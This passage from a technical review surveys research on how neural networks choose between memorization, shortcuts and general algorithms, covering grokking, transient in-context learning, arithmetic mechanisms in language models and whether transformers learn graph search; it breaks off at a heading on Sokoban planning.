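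Changing the optimizer can reverse the bias. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most set-ups, but not when a residual network learned from images with Adam, another common optimizer.

### Simplicity as compression

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a model that predicts the labels, plus corrections wherever the predictions are uncertain or wrong. A better model takes more bits to describe but saves bits on every label. The ideal learner picks the model with the smallest total:

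$$\hat p_N = \arg\min_p \Big[\,L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\Big]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the description length of model $p$ and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions $p_x$ differ from the true probabilities $p^*_x$.

Suppose the background rule for birds costs 100 bits and leaves 0.10 excess bits per label, while a rule about the birds themselves costs 1,000 bits and leaves 0.01. (If the true labels are certain, these correspond to being right about 98.7% and 99.9% of the time.)

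| Training examples | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 bits | 1,010 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 2,000 |

The bird rule gives the shorter total description once $N$ exceeds $(1{,}000 - 100)/(0.10 - 0.01) = 10{,}000$. Up to about 111 examples, listing the labels at one bit each takes fewer bits than using either rule. Marty and colleagues therefore regard memorization as the rational choice when data are scarce.

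The calculation also explains the extreme result from 2020. If two features predict the training labels equally well, increasing $N$ gives neither an advantage, so the simpler rule still wins. More data from the same source therefore can't correct a shortcut that never fails in training.

A robust rule can also lose out when there is too much data. Imagine a model that works out where each photograph was taken from details of the vegetation, and adjusts its guess to the birds and backgrounds common there. It might take 10,000 bits and leave no excess. It beats the bird rule once $N$ passes $9{,}000/0.01 = 900{,}000$, but it may fail in a place it has never seen. The bird rule is therefore best only between 10,000 and 900,000 examples. Marty and colleagues call such a range the *robustness window*. The window would be empty if the location model took less than 1,100 bits, because it would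 then overtake the bird rule before the bird rule overtook the background rule.

### Colored digits

To test this account, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The images came from two environments. In one, high digits were red and low digits green, and in the other the colors were reversed. Three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so color alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. A rule that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 excess bits per label, so the advantage of using shape grows quickly with the number of labels. Networks relied on color when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

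For the upper end of the window, they used equal numbers of images from each environment, which made color useless by itself. They also gave 15% of the images the wrong label, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 85% of the time. Each image had a pattern of dots along one edge, one of 50 used only in its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify an image's environment and then predict its label exactly from color. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the patterns at larger ones.

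Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. As the account predicts, networks switched to patterns later when there were more of them, and switched to shape earlier when color was less reliable. Real networks switched gradually, though, while the ideal learner switches all at once.

The way description length was measured weakens the result somewhat. A feature's description length was the sum of the excess errors networks made before learning it, when trained on data in which only that feature was informative. A feature therefore counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples. This makes the prediction less surprising than if description length had come from an independent measure, such as the length of a program. The prediction still isn't circular, because the networks didn't have to choose between features during the measurement.

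### When a short rule is hard to find

The compression account also leaves out how much training it takes to find a rule. Paren gave networks strings of bits labeled with the parity of a hidden half of the positions. An 18-bit string has 48,620 possible halves, so specifying the right one takes fewer than 16 bits. Yet after 10,000 training steps on 80,000 examples, a transformer got 50.6% of its training examples right. With 8,000 examples, it got 88.9% of them right and 75.7% of new ones. The larger dataset slowed training, but after 100,000 steps on it the transformer had learned the rule perfectly.

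Plain feed-forward networks did better than the transformers on complex parities when they had more data, but worse with noisy labels, which they tended to memorize. Paren treats this as a rough comparison, since the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings. A short rule can still be very hard for gradient descent to find, and a search program might be such a rule.

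### Noise that makes the wrong rule look right

Peters and colleagues found that simplicity bias can keep a transformer from learning the correct rule even when that rule fits the training data nearly as well as any other. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the network, which was meant to learn the rule for clean strings.

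A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the answer is yes only if three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.25. When the network receives three 1s, the chance that the original bits were also all 1 is $0.75^3$, or about 0.42, so the best guess is no, as it is for every other string. The best predictor is therefore a constant with a sensitivity of 0, even though the original rule has a sensitivity of 0.75. Peters and colleagues show that for random functions of many bits, noise lowers the sensitivity of the best predictor on average.

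Parity is an exception because it remains the best predictor of its own noisy data, as does the majority of an odd number of bits. The median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at finding the majority of a few relevant bits. Transformers could also learn the parity of 4 bits out of 20 despite the noise, so a preference for low sensitivity doesn't prevent them from learning a sensitive function. But they usually failed on 3,200 randomly generated functions, and did worse when the best predictor for the noisy data was much less sensitive than the true rule. In many of these cases, that predictor was also more accurate on the noisy data, which would explain the failures without any simplicity bias.

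To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues constructed a case where the true rule and a much less sensitive one were about equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the less sensitive one. When the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only if the reward was about the right strength. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, because they memorized the training data. These effects appeared only when the noise was fairly heavy, and it is unclear whether ordinary text is noisy in a comparable way.

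### Can one bias suit every task?

If transformers favor the wrong functions for some tasks, changing the architecture might help. A transformer applies a fixed curve, called its activation function, to numbers inside its layers. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues replaced this curve with one they optimized for a single task. They then froze that curve and trained new networks with it from scratch.

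On algorithmic tasks such as addition, copying and checking brackets, this helped a lot. Networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and some generalized better. But a curve that suited one task rarely helped with another, and many hurt performance. For language and code, the improvements were small, though somewhat larger for code, and they carried over much better between datasets.

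The standard transformer's bias thus seems fairly well suited to language and poorly suited to algorithms. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data. None of their algorithmic tasks required comparing plans, so the experiments don't show which activation function would favor search.

### Is search simple?

A bias toward low sensitivity can't favor search over a heuristic that gives the same answers, or the reverse, because sensitivity depends only on which output goes with which input. The same is true of a bias toward short description length, when that means the length of the shortest program for a function, as in Musat's theorem. For example, breadth-first search and dead-end filling return the same route on mazes without loops, so they compute the same function there. Simplicity bias of this kind affects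 a network's answers, but whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it computes them.

Measures of the computation itself can distinguish the two, but how they rank search depends on the architecture. The search program for the 30-by-30 maze took 2,000 bits. A network without loops can't reuse the instruction that updates a cell, so it has to lay out 180,000 separate updates (900 cells in each of 200 rounds) before it traces the route back. Jacot expects small circuits to be a poor substitute for short programs when the running time is much longer than the description, as it is here. A looped network could use one block for all 200 rounds, so its parameter norm could stay close to what the short program requires. Weight decay might therefore favor search in a looped network but discourage it in one without loops.

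Heuristics don't always take less computation, either. If a network has to produce the whole route in one forward pass, it must simulate up to 1,800 moves one after another to follow the wall, while search needs 200 rounds to reach the goal and up to 200 more steps to trace the route back. If the network makes only one move per pass, wall following again takes less computation than search.

Whether pressure for compactness favors search also depends on the training mazes, which is one reason writers disagree about it. The wall follower was 1,500 bits shorter than the search program. If its failures add an average of 0.1 bits per maze, search gives the shorter total after 15,000 mazes. If all the walls in every training maze connect to the outer wall, the wall follower never fails, and its total stays shorter however many mazes there are.

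## When does memorization displace a general algorithm?

A network can contain both a memorized solution and a general one. Even when both answer every training example correctly, further training can strengthen one and weaken the other. Experiments on small transformers have shown shifts in both directions. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether training can remove a general method a network already has.

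### Grokking

The standard example is modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer that receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trains on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs.

A neural network trained to add pairs of numbers modulo 113 can memorize the answers to the pairs in its training data. It can also turn each number into an angle and add the angles, so that going past 112 leads back to 0. This trigonometric method works for every pair, including those the network has never seen. Neel Nanda and colleagues found it inside trained networks.

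In grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues discovered in 2021, a network first memorizes its training pairs, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After a long period in which training seems to have nothing left to improve, its accuracy on new pairs rises to 100%.

The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. Its error keeps shrinking as the right answer's score rises further above the others. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, and training reduces the sum of the error and this penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one lowers this sum even if every answer stays the same.

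"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" attributes grokking, in which a network generalizes long after fitting its training data, to three conditions. The task must allow both a circuit that generalizes and one that only memorizes, the general circuit must be more efficient, and it must take longer to learn. The paper tests whether these conditions are enough with a simulation in which gradient descent adjusts the strengths of two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one not. The simulation grokked when all three conditions held. When the general table was made less efficient, the error on new examples never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the general one was strong from the start, so generalization was not delayed.

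### The critical dataset size

Memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so it has to store the answer, which requires larger weights. A general circuit doesn't have to change because it already gives the right answer to every new example.

There should therefore be a *critical dataset size* at which the two are equally efficient. As an invented example, suppose that the general circuit needs squared weights totaling 1,200 to reach a certain score, and that memorization needs 1 for each stored pair. Memorization is then cheaper below 1,200 pairs and the general circuit is cheaper above. (The argument resembles the compression account of shortcuts, with weight in place of bits.)

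To measure the efficiency of memorization alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which leave nothing else to learn. To measure the general circuit's efficiency, they used networks trained on many pairs and checked that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting point, so the critical size differs somewhat from run to run.

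### Ungrokking

If the account is right, it should be possible to make a network lose its general solution by removing training examples. Varma and colleagues first trained a network on the full dataset until it answered new pairs perfectly. They then continued training it on a small subset of that dataset, with the answers unchanged.

At that point, the trigonometric circuit still gave the right answer to every pair in the subset, but memorizing so few pairs takes less weight than the circuit does. Gradient descent could therefore lower the total by strengthening memorized answers. As these contributed more to the scores, the general circuit became less necessary, and weight decay shrank it. Eventually the network had mostly memorized the subset, and its accuracy on other pairs fell almost to zero. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*.

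Two details support their explanation over ordinary forgetting, in which new material overwrites old. The collapse happened quite suddenly below a certain subset size, and that size was nearly the same whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, since stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. Ungrokking also occurred on other small algorithmic tasks.

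Gradient descent can thus remove a general algorithm that still works perfectly, just because memorizing the examples left in the training set has become more efficient.

Near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of memorization and the general algorithm. Among 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least 6 clearly settled at a middling accuracy on new pairs, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

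The theory's biggest gap is that grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. They also expect changes to be less abrupt in realistic networks, because modular addition has no useful circuits between pure memorization and a fully general method, while language probably has many.

### A general skill that fades during training

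A network can also lose a general method while its training data stay the same. *In-context learning* means working out an answer from examples in the input, without changing the weights. *In-weights learning* means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed a task that a transformer could solve completely by either method.

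Each input was eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

Singh and colleagues tested for in-context learning by giving the characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each input. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right half the time. In another test, none of the eight images matched the ninth, so only a memorized label could help.

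In-context learning appeared early, peaked and then declined, while in-weights learning slowly increased. The error on the training task kept falling throughout, so the decline wasn't visible from that measure alone. An earlier study of the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

The number of characters mattered more than the number of images. Two datasets each had 256,000 labeled images, but one had 12,800 characters with 20 images each and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 each. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more gradually on the dataset with more characters. Each character appears less often in that dataset, which probably makes its label slower to memorize.

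The effect of skewed data depended on the degree of skew. In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Singh and colleagues imitated this pattern by making the frequency of the character at rank $x$ proportional to $x^{-a}$. At $a = 1$, in-context learning peaked much later and declined slowly, but at $a = 2$ it never appeared. With 1,600 characters, the ten most common make up about 37% of the data at $a = 1$ and 94% at $a = 2$, so at $a = 2$ memorizing a few labels is nearly enough to do the task.

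Penalizing the squares of the weights was the most effective way to preserve in-context learning. A moderate penalty stopped the decline for as long as the experiments lasted, and in-weights learning faded instead. Under stronger penalties, the decline returned. This suggests that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights, as the general circuit does in modular addition. Some other factor favored memorization when there was no penalty.

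### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a network would learn a general method first and then abandon it. In one of the paper's tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, each with its own mix of colors, and has to predict the next ball. $D$ is the task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in training.

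The *memorizing predictor* treats the current urn as one of the $D$ from training and weights each of them by how well it fits the balls drawn so far. The *generalizing predictor* allows for any mix of colors the urn-making process could have produced, which in practice means counting the colors drawn.

Suppose there were only two training urns, with 20% and 70% red balls, and nine of the first ten balls drawn are red. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all probability to the second urn, so it puts the chance of another red ball at about 70%. The generalizing predictor, if it starts by treating all mixes of two colors as equally likely, puts it at $(9+1)/(10+2)$, or 83%. The memorizing predictor does better on urns from training, but on a new urn with 90% red balls, its estimate can never go above 70%, however many balls are drawn.

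Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. The weights come from Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible each predictor was before training with how well it explains the data. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorization after $N$ training steps is

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

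Here $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks, and $K_G$ and $K_M$ are their description lengths. All four can depend on $D$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the transformer's behavior. The memorizing predictor's weight in the average is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, so the two predictors have equal weight at $\eta = 0$.

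The complexity term doesn't change during training. The memorizing predictor has a longer description because it includes a list of all the urns, so at the start it is at a disadvantage. But it also predicts the training data better, and the loss term grows with every step. Unless the urns are very few or the advantage is very small, the network begins closer to the generalizing predictor and later moves toward memorization. The odds are even at

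$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More urns make the list longer, which raises the numerator. They also leave fewer gaps between the mixes seen in training, so knowing the exact list helps less and the denominator falls. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the numerator would quadruple the time until memorization takes over, and halving the denominator as well would make it sixteen times as long. If the two predictors became practically identical on the training tasks, memorization might never take over.

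With only the three constants to fit, the formula closely matched transformers on the urns and two other tasks. In linear regression, for example, it explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The time until the switch grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, although the last observed points drifted away from the predicted curve. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) has since given an exact solution of the training process for a much simpler case, a single layer of linear attention.

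Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the description lengths by compressing each predictor's code and data. These estimates are rougher than the fit suggests, because a short program may still be hard for a transformer to run. They also chose tasks with only two plausible predictors.

This account is compatible with grokking, where long training favors the general solution, because memorization has a different advantage in each task. In modular addition, the memorizing and general circuits both fit the training pairs, so the outcome depends on how much weight each needs. In the urn task, memorization predicts the training data better, so more training adds to its advantage. The number of urns plays much the same role as the number of training pairs, and more variety in either favors the general method.

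The effect of network size depends on which part grows. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorization when they widened the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that in-context learning lasted longer when they enlarged the vectors that carry information between layers. These results may well be compatible, because earlier research indicates that MLP layers store much of what a network memorizes. Widening them therefore adds storage, while larger vectors give competing circuits more room to coexist.

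### Competing strategies can help each other

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that in-context and in-weights learning share parts even though they compete. They studied a smaller version of the character task, using a transformer with two attention layers, which move information between positions. The model received only two labeled images before the one it had to label.

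The strategy that replaced in-context learning relied only partly on memorization. The network recalled which label belonged to a character, but it could use this knowledge only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network early in training gave the label paired with the character in the input, but late in training it gave the label it remembered, even though that label was now attached to the wrong image.

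The second layer barely changed during this switch. In both strategies, it found the right label and copied it to the output. The first layer changed from linking each label with the image before it to processing each label by itself.

This sharing probably explains why in-context learning appeared at all. When the researchers randomized the labels so that only in-context learning could work, a new network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the other strategy. Having an alternative strategy therefore made in-context learning easier to acquire, unless the network had already fully learned to rely on remembered labels. In that case, in-context learning did not emerge, even on data that allowed it.

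A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. It has four sets of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which gradient descent has to move toward their targets $a^*$, $b^*$, $c^*$ and $d^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \kappa\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

In-context learning requires $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the competing strategy requires $d$, $b$ and $c$. The last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. In-context learning forms first because $d$ is larger and takes longer to learn. But as long as $\mu$ is above 0, in-context learning alone can't bring the loss to zero, so the competing strategy keeps improving and eventually drives $a$ back toward zero.

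If $\mu$ is 0, the faster strategy stays. The researchers therefore looked for what put in-context learning at a disadvantage in the real task. The matching image in the input had always been a different drawing of the same character, which makes a match less exact than a memorized association. When they used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer on the original task. Whether a general method survives can thus depend on a fairly small disadvantage in how well it fits the training data.

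### Evidence from language models

These results all come from small transformers on artificial tasks. Large language models still learn in context very well after long training. Ordinary text has a huge number of distinct words and moderately skewed word frequencies, and both properties delayed the decline in the character task. Developers also commonly use weight decay.

A narrower skill does seem to fade in real language models. A reader can tell that "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without knowing either word. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested for this skill in saved versions of BERT, an early language model, from different points in its training. They replaced the noun and adjective in simple sentences with random vectors that carried no information about any word, then used a simple classifier to try to identify the part of speech from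 the model's internal activity.

The classifier's accuracy rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end. Accuracy declined similarly in Pythia-1.4B. When real words were in the wrong places, as in "the happy is dog", BERT increasingly represented each word by its usual part of speech rather than by its position.

This is the best evidence that such a decline happens outside artificial tasks, but it concerns only one grammatical skill. Random vectors may also become less like the model's real word vectors as training proceeds, so part of the drop could come from unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a general method.

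Repeatedly resetting the word vectors during training preserved the network's ability to use context, at least in small models on an artificial grammar task, because the network could never rely on what it had stored about a word. Weight penalties did not preserve this ability. When Anand and colleagues stopped the resets after an initial period, the network memorized common words but still used context for rare ones. So memorization doesn't have to displace the general method everywhere, and each can handle the inputs it suits best.

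### Does a language model add or remember?

Children learn a general algorithm for addition, so arithmetic is a natural place to look for one in a large model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer short problems, such as 226 − 68, in a single forward pass. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics".

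One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a certain remainder or pattern of digits. Each is too crude to give the answer alone, but together they can identify it. If one neuron raised the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 would get a boost from all three.

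Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applied, and usually by less on other problems.

They also used saved versions of Pythia-6.9B to check whether these heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm. Removing the relevant heuristics ruined accuracy even in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, saved at 23,000 training steps. The rest of training, up to 143,000 steps, mostly added to the same collection of heuristics. The heuristics therefore seem to have been the main method from the start, rather than displacing an algorithm.

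Later studies suggest that the collection is more orderly than "bag" implies. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three of these mid-sized models or their close relatives represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line. To add 26 and 38 on the circle of period 10, a model combines six tenths of a turn with eight tenths, which makes one full turn and four tenths, so the sum ends in 4. The circle of period 100 gives the sum's approximate size, 64. This is close to the method that small networks learn when they grok modular addition. This account fit addition well but fit some other operations, including integer division, less well.

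The same mechanism also works on months, weekdays and hours. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B what month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the model's internal state from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, it often answered with the sum it had computed for the month question. That sum was often correct even when the model had named the wrong month, as with twenty months after October.

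*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama models use a shared set of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

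These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a certain last digit counts as a heuristic in one and as part of a circle of period 10 in the other. The 28 neurons form separate groups, each responsible for one period. For adding small numbers, at least, Llama seems to have a reusable method built from simple parts, rather than a table of memorized sums or the procedure children learn.

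Adding long numbers shows how far such methods can be from a reliable algorithm. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google asked leading 2025 models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the sum. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which did much better. In most mistakes, the model had either shifted one number by a few places or carried wrongly where a column added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro without code.

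The carrying errors seemed to occur independently of one another. If a model goes wrong at each such column with probability $p$, it gets $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns, so even a 1% error rate per column would make about one sum in six wrong. A model that had only memorized sums would be unlikely to do this well. These mistakes look more like those of a general procedure with unreliable steps, though we can't tell from the errors alone what happens inside the model.

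## When do networks learn to search?

Search means exploring possibilities, many of which lead nowhere, as in finding a way through a maze or a winning move in chess. Adding two numbers, by contrast, takes a fixed series of steps. The claim that a network searches combines three separate claims. Search is *representable* if some setting of the network's weights would carry it out. Search is *learned* if training reaches such a setting. Search *determines the output* if the network's answer follows what the search found. Each of the last two can be false even when the ones before it are true, so a proof that a network could search is weak evidence about what a trained network does.

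### Which nodes are connected?

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, like the cells of a maze and the openings between them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict which pairs of nodes have a path between them. The input is the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, a square table with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes, 1s on the diagonal, and 0s everywhere else. The 1s on the diagonal let a path stay at a node for a step.

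Multiplying this matrix by itself reveals longer paths. The entry of $A^k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ counts the ways to get from node $i$ to node $j$ in $k$ steps, so it is above 0 exactly when the two nodes are at most $k$ steps apart. In a chain of four nodes, for example, the entry for the two ends is 0 in $A$ and $A^2$, and 1 in $A^3$. Computing these powers is much like running the labeling stage of breadth-first search from every node at once.

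Attention layers suit this method well. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyze, each layer computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h\,W h^{\top}\big)\,h$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, $h$ is what the layer receives, $W$ holds its weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Because $h$ appears three times, a layer that receives powers of $A$ up to $A^k$ can produce powers up to $A^{3k}$. One layer therefore reaches 3 steps, two layers reach 9 and three reach 27.

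Ye and colleagues prove that a network with $L$ layers can answer correctly for every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ steps apart. They also prove that, if the graphs are large enough, every $L$-layer network with nonnegative weights fails on some graph with two connected nodes $3^L + 1$ steps apart. The trained networks had the same limit, although their weights could be negative. Two-layer networks were reliable up to 9 steps and three-layer networks up to 27.

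Network depth has a similar effect in *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. Ma and Sojoudi study transformers that write out this search step by step in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026). They prove that a network with $k \geq 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead when it chooses a branch. Ten layers are enough to look 129 steps ahead, so even fairly shallow networks can represent quite long searches.

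### Counting links instead

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks almost always got every pair of nodes right on new random graphs, but almost never did on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The ends of each chain are 9 steps apart, the most two layers can handle, so the networks had failed to learn a solution they could represent. Adding layers and tuning the training settings did not help.

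The networks had come to rely on the heuristic of calling two nodes connected if both have many links. This usually works in a random graph, because well-linked nodes tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails badly on two separate cliques, groups in which every node links to every other. Each node in a ten-node clique has nine links, so the heuristic calls nodes in different cliques connected even though no path joins them.

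Ye and colleagues show how both methods fit into one layer. If relabeling the nodes makes no difference to how a layer works, its weights must have the form

$$W = P \otimes I + Q \otimes J$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones. $P$ and $Q$ are small tables that set the strength of the two parts, and $\otimes$ means that each of their numbers multiplies a whole copy of $I$ or $J$. The part with $I$ combines information only along links, and this produces the powers of $A$. The part with $J$ adds up information from all nodes regardless of links. Each row of the product $AJ$, for instance, just repeats the number of links that one node has (counting the link to itself).

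For the first 200 or so of 10,000 training steps, both parts grow, because both give correct answers for easy pairs. After that, the outcome depends on the examples. Consider a one-layer network, which reaches 3 steps, and a chain of five nodes. The ends are 4 steps apart, so the algorithm gives them a score of 0 however strong it becomes. Only link counting can raise that score, so training strengthens link counting. A graph in two pieces has the opposite effect, because link counting gives positive scores to pairs with no path between them, and training reduces it. If nearly all connected pairs are within the network's reach, the algorithm takes care of them and link counting shrinks away. (The proof makes some simplifying assumptions, including that no weight is negative.)

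This resembles the bandit agent whose lifetime was too short for learning to be worthwhile. In both cases, a fixed rule does better where the flexible method can't work. But for the graph networks, training on examples they can't solve also worsens their answers to problems they could otherwise solve.

Leaving those examples out of training helps. When Ye and colleagues trained the same two-layer transformer only on graphs with no distance above 9, it succeeded on the pairs of ten-node chains and did better on the cliques. Leaving out too much also hurts, since one-layer networks that saw no distance above 2 failed at distance 3. A few examples beyond the limit did little harm. Networks still solved the chains perfectly as long as the algorithm made up more than about 90% of the weights, measured by their squares.

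### When hard examples are too rare

Random graphs can also contain too few long paths. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) gave small transformers a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and asked for the next node on the way to the goal. They measured difficulty by how many steps ahead a network has to search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In their random graphs this was usually 1 or 2, and a network trained on these graphs did poorly on problems that needed 5.

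They then designed training examples in which every distance up to 20 was equally common and shortcuts did not work. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes, including kinds it had not trained on.

To find out how it did this, Saparov and colleagues changed parts of the input and individual attention weights, then traced the effects. Each node's representation stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, a merge adds node 5 to node 1's set. The sets can double in size at every layer, so six layers could in principle build sets of 64 nodes.

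The network did not make full use of this. When the training problems needed at most 12 steps, it could also solve problems that needed 13 or 14, but no more. Many of its merges combined smaller sets than were available. Six layers are more than enough for 12 steps even with inefficient merging, so nothing in training favored the efficient merging that would have solved longer problems.

Larger graphs made the algorithm much harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Adding parameters did not reduce the training needed to find the solution, and the difficulty remained when networks could write out intermediate steps.

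*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested networks that had no easier examples to build on. Its graphs are stars, with several branches of equal length leading out from a center. The network is given the links and the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. Each network trained on a single branch length and was scored only on its final answer.

A small transformer learned to solve branches of up to 3 steps this way, and GPT-4o, a far larger model, learned to solve up to 5. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, solved up to 7 with examples in its prompt and no written reasoning. Models trained directly on branches of 6, 7 or 8 steps did no better than chance. Yet some models trained on shorter branches could solve branches of up to 8 steps, so they could carry out longer searches than they could learn from direct training.

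The course of training suggests why. Networks first learned to name any neighbor of the center, which is right only by chance. The small transformer then either learned the full search and reached perfect accuracy, or memorized its training graphs. A search that traces back only part of a branch doesn't identify the first node, so it is no more accurate than guessing, and gradient descent has no partial improvement to reinforce. When training problems vary in distance, as in the experiments of Saparov and colleagues, a network can learn one step of the search from easy problems and then repeat it for harder ones.

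### Looking ahead in ordinary text

Language models also do some planning in ordinary text, not only in artificial graph puzzles. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning if it internally represents a future word, and this representation both leads the model to write that word and changes the text before it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

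Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model picks a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) later tested much smaller open models on rhymes and found no such planning. Changing their internal activity at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 lines, while changing it just before the rhyming word did. Even when a model does plan a word in advance, representing one future word is much less than comparing several ways to continue.

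### How a Sokoban network plans

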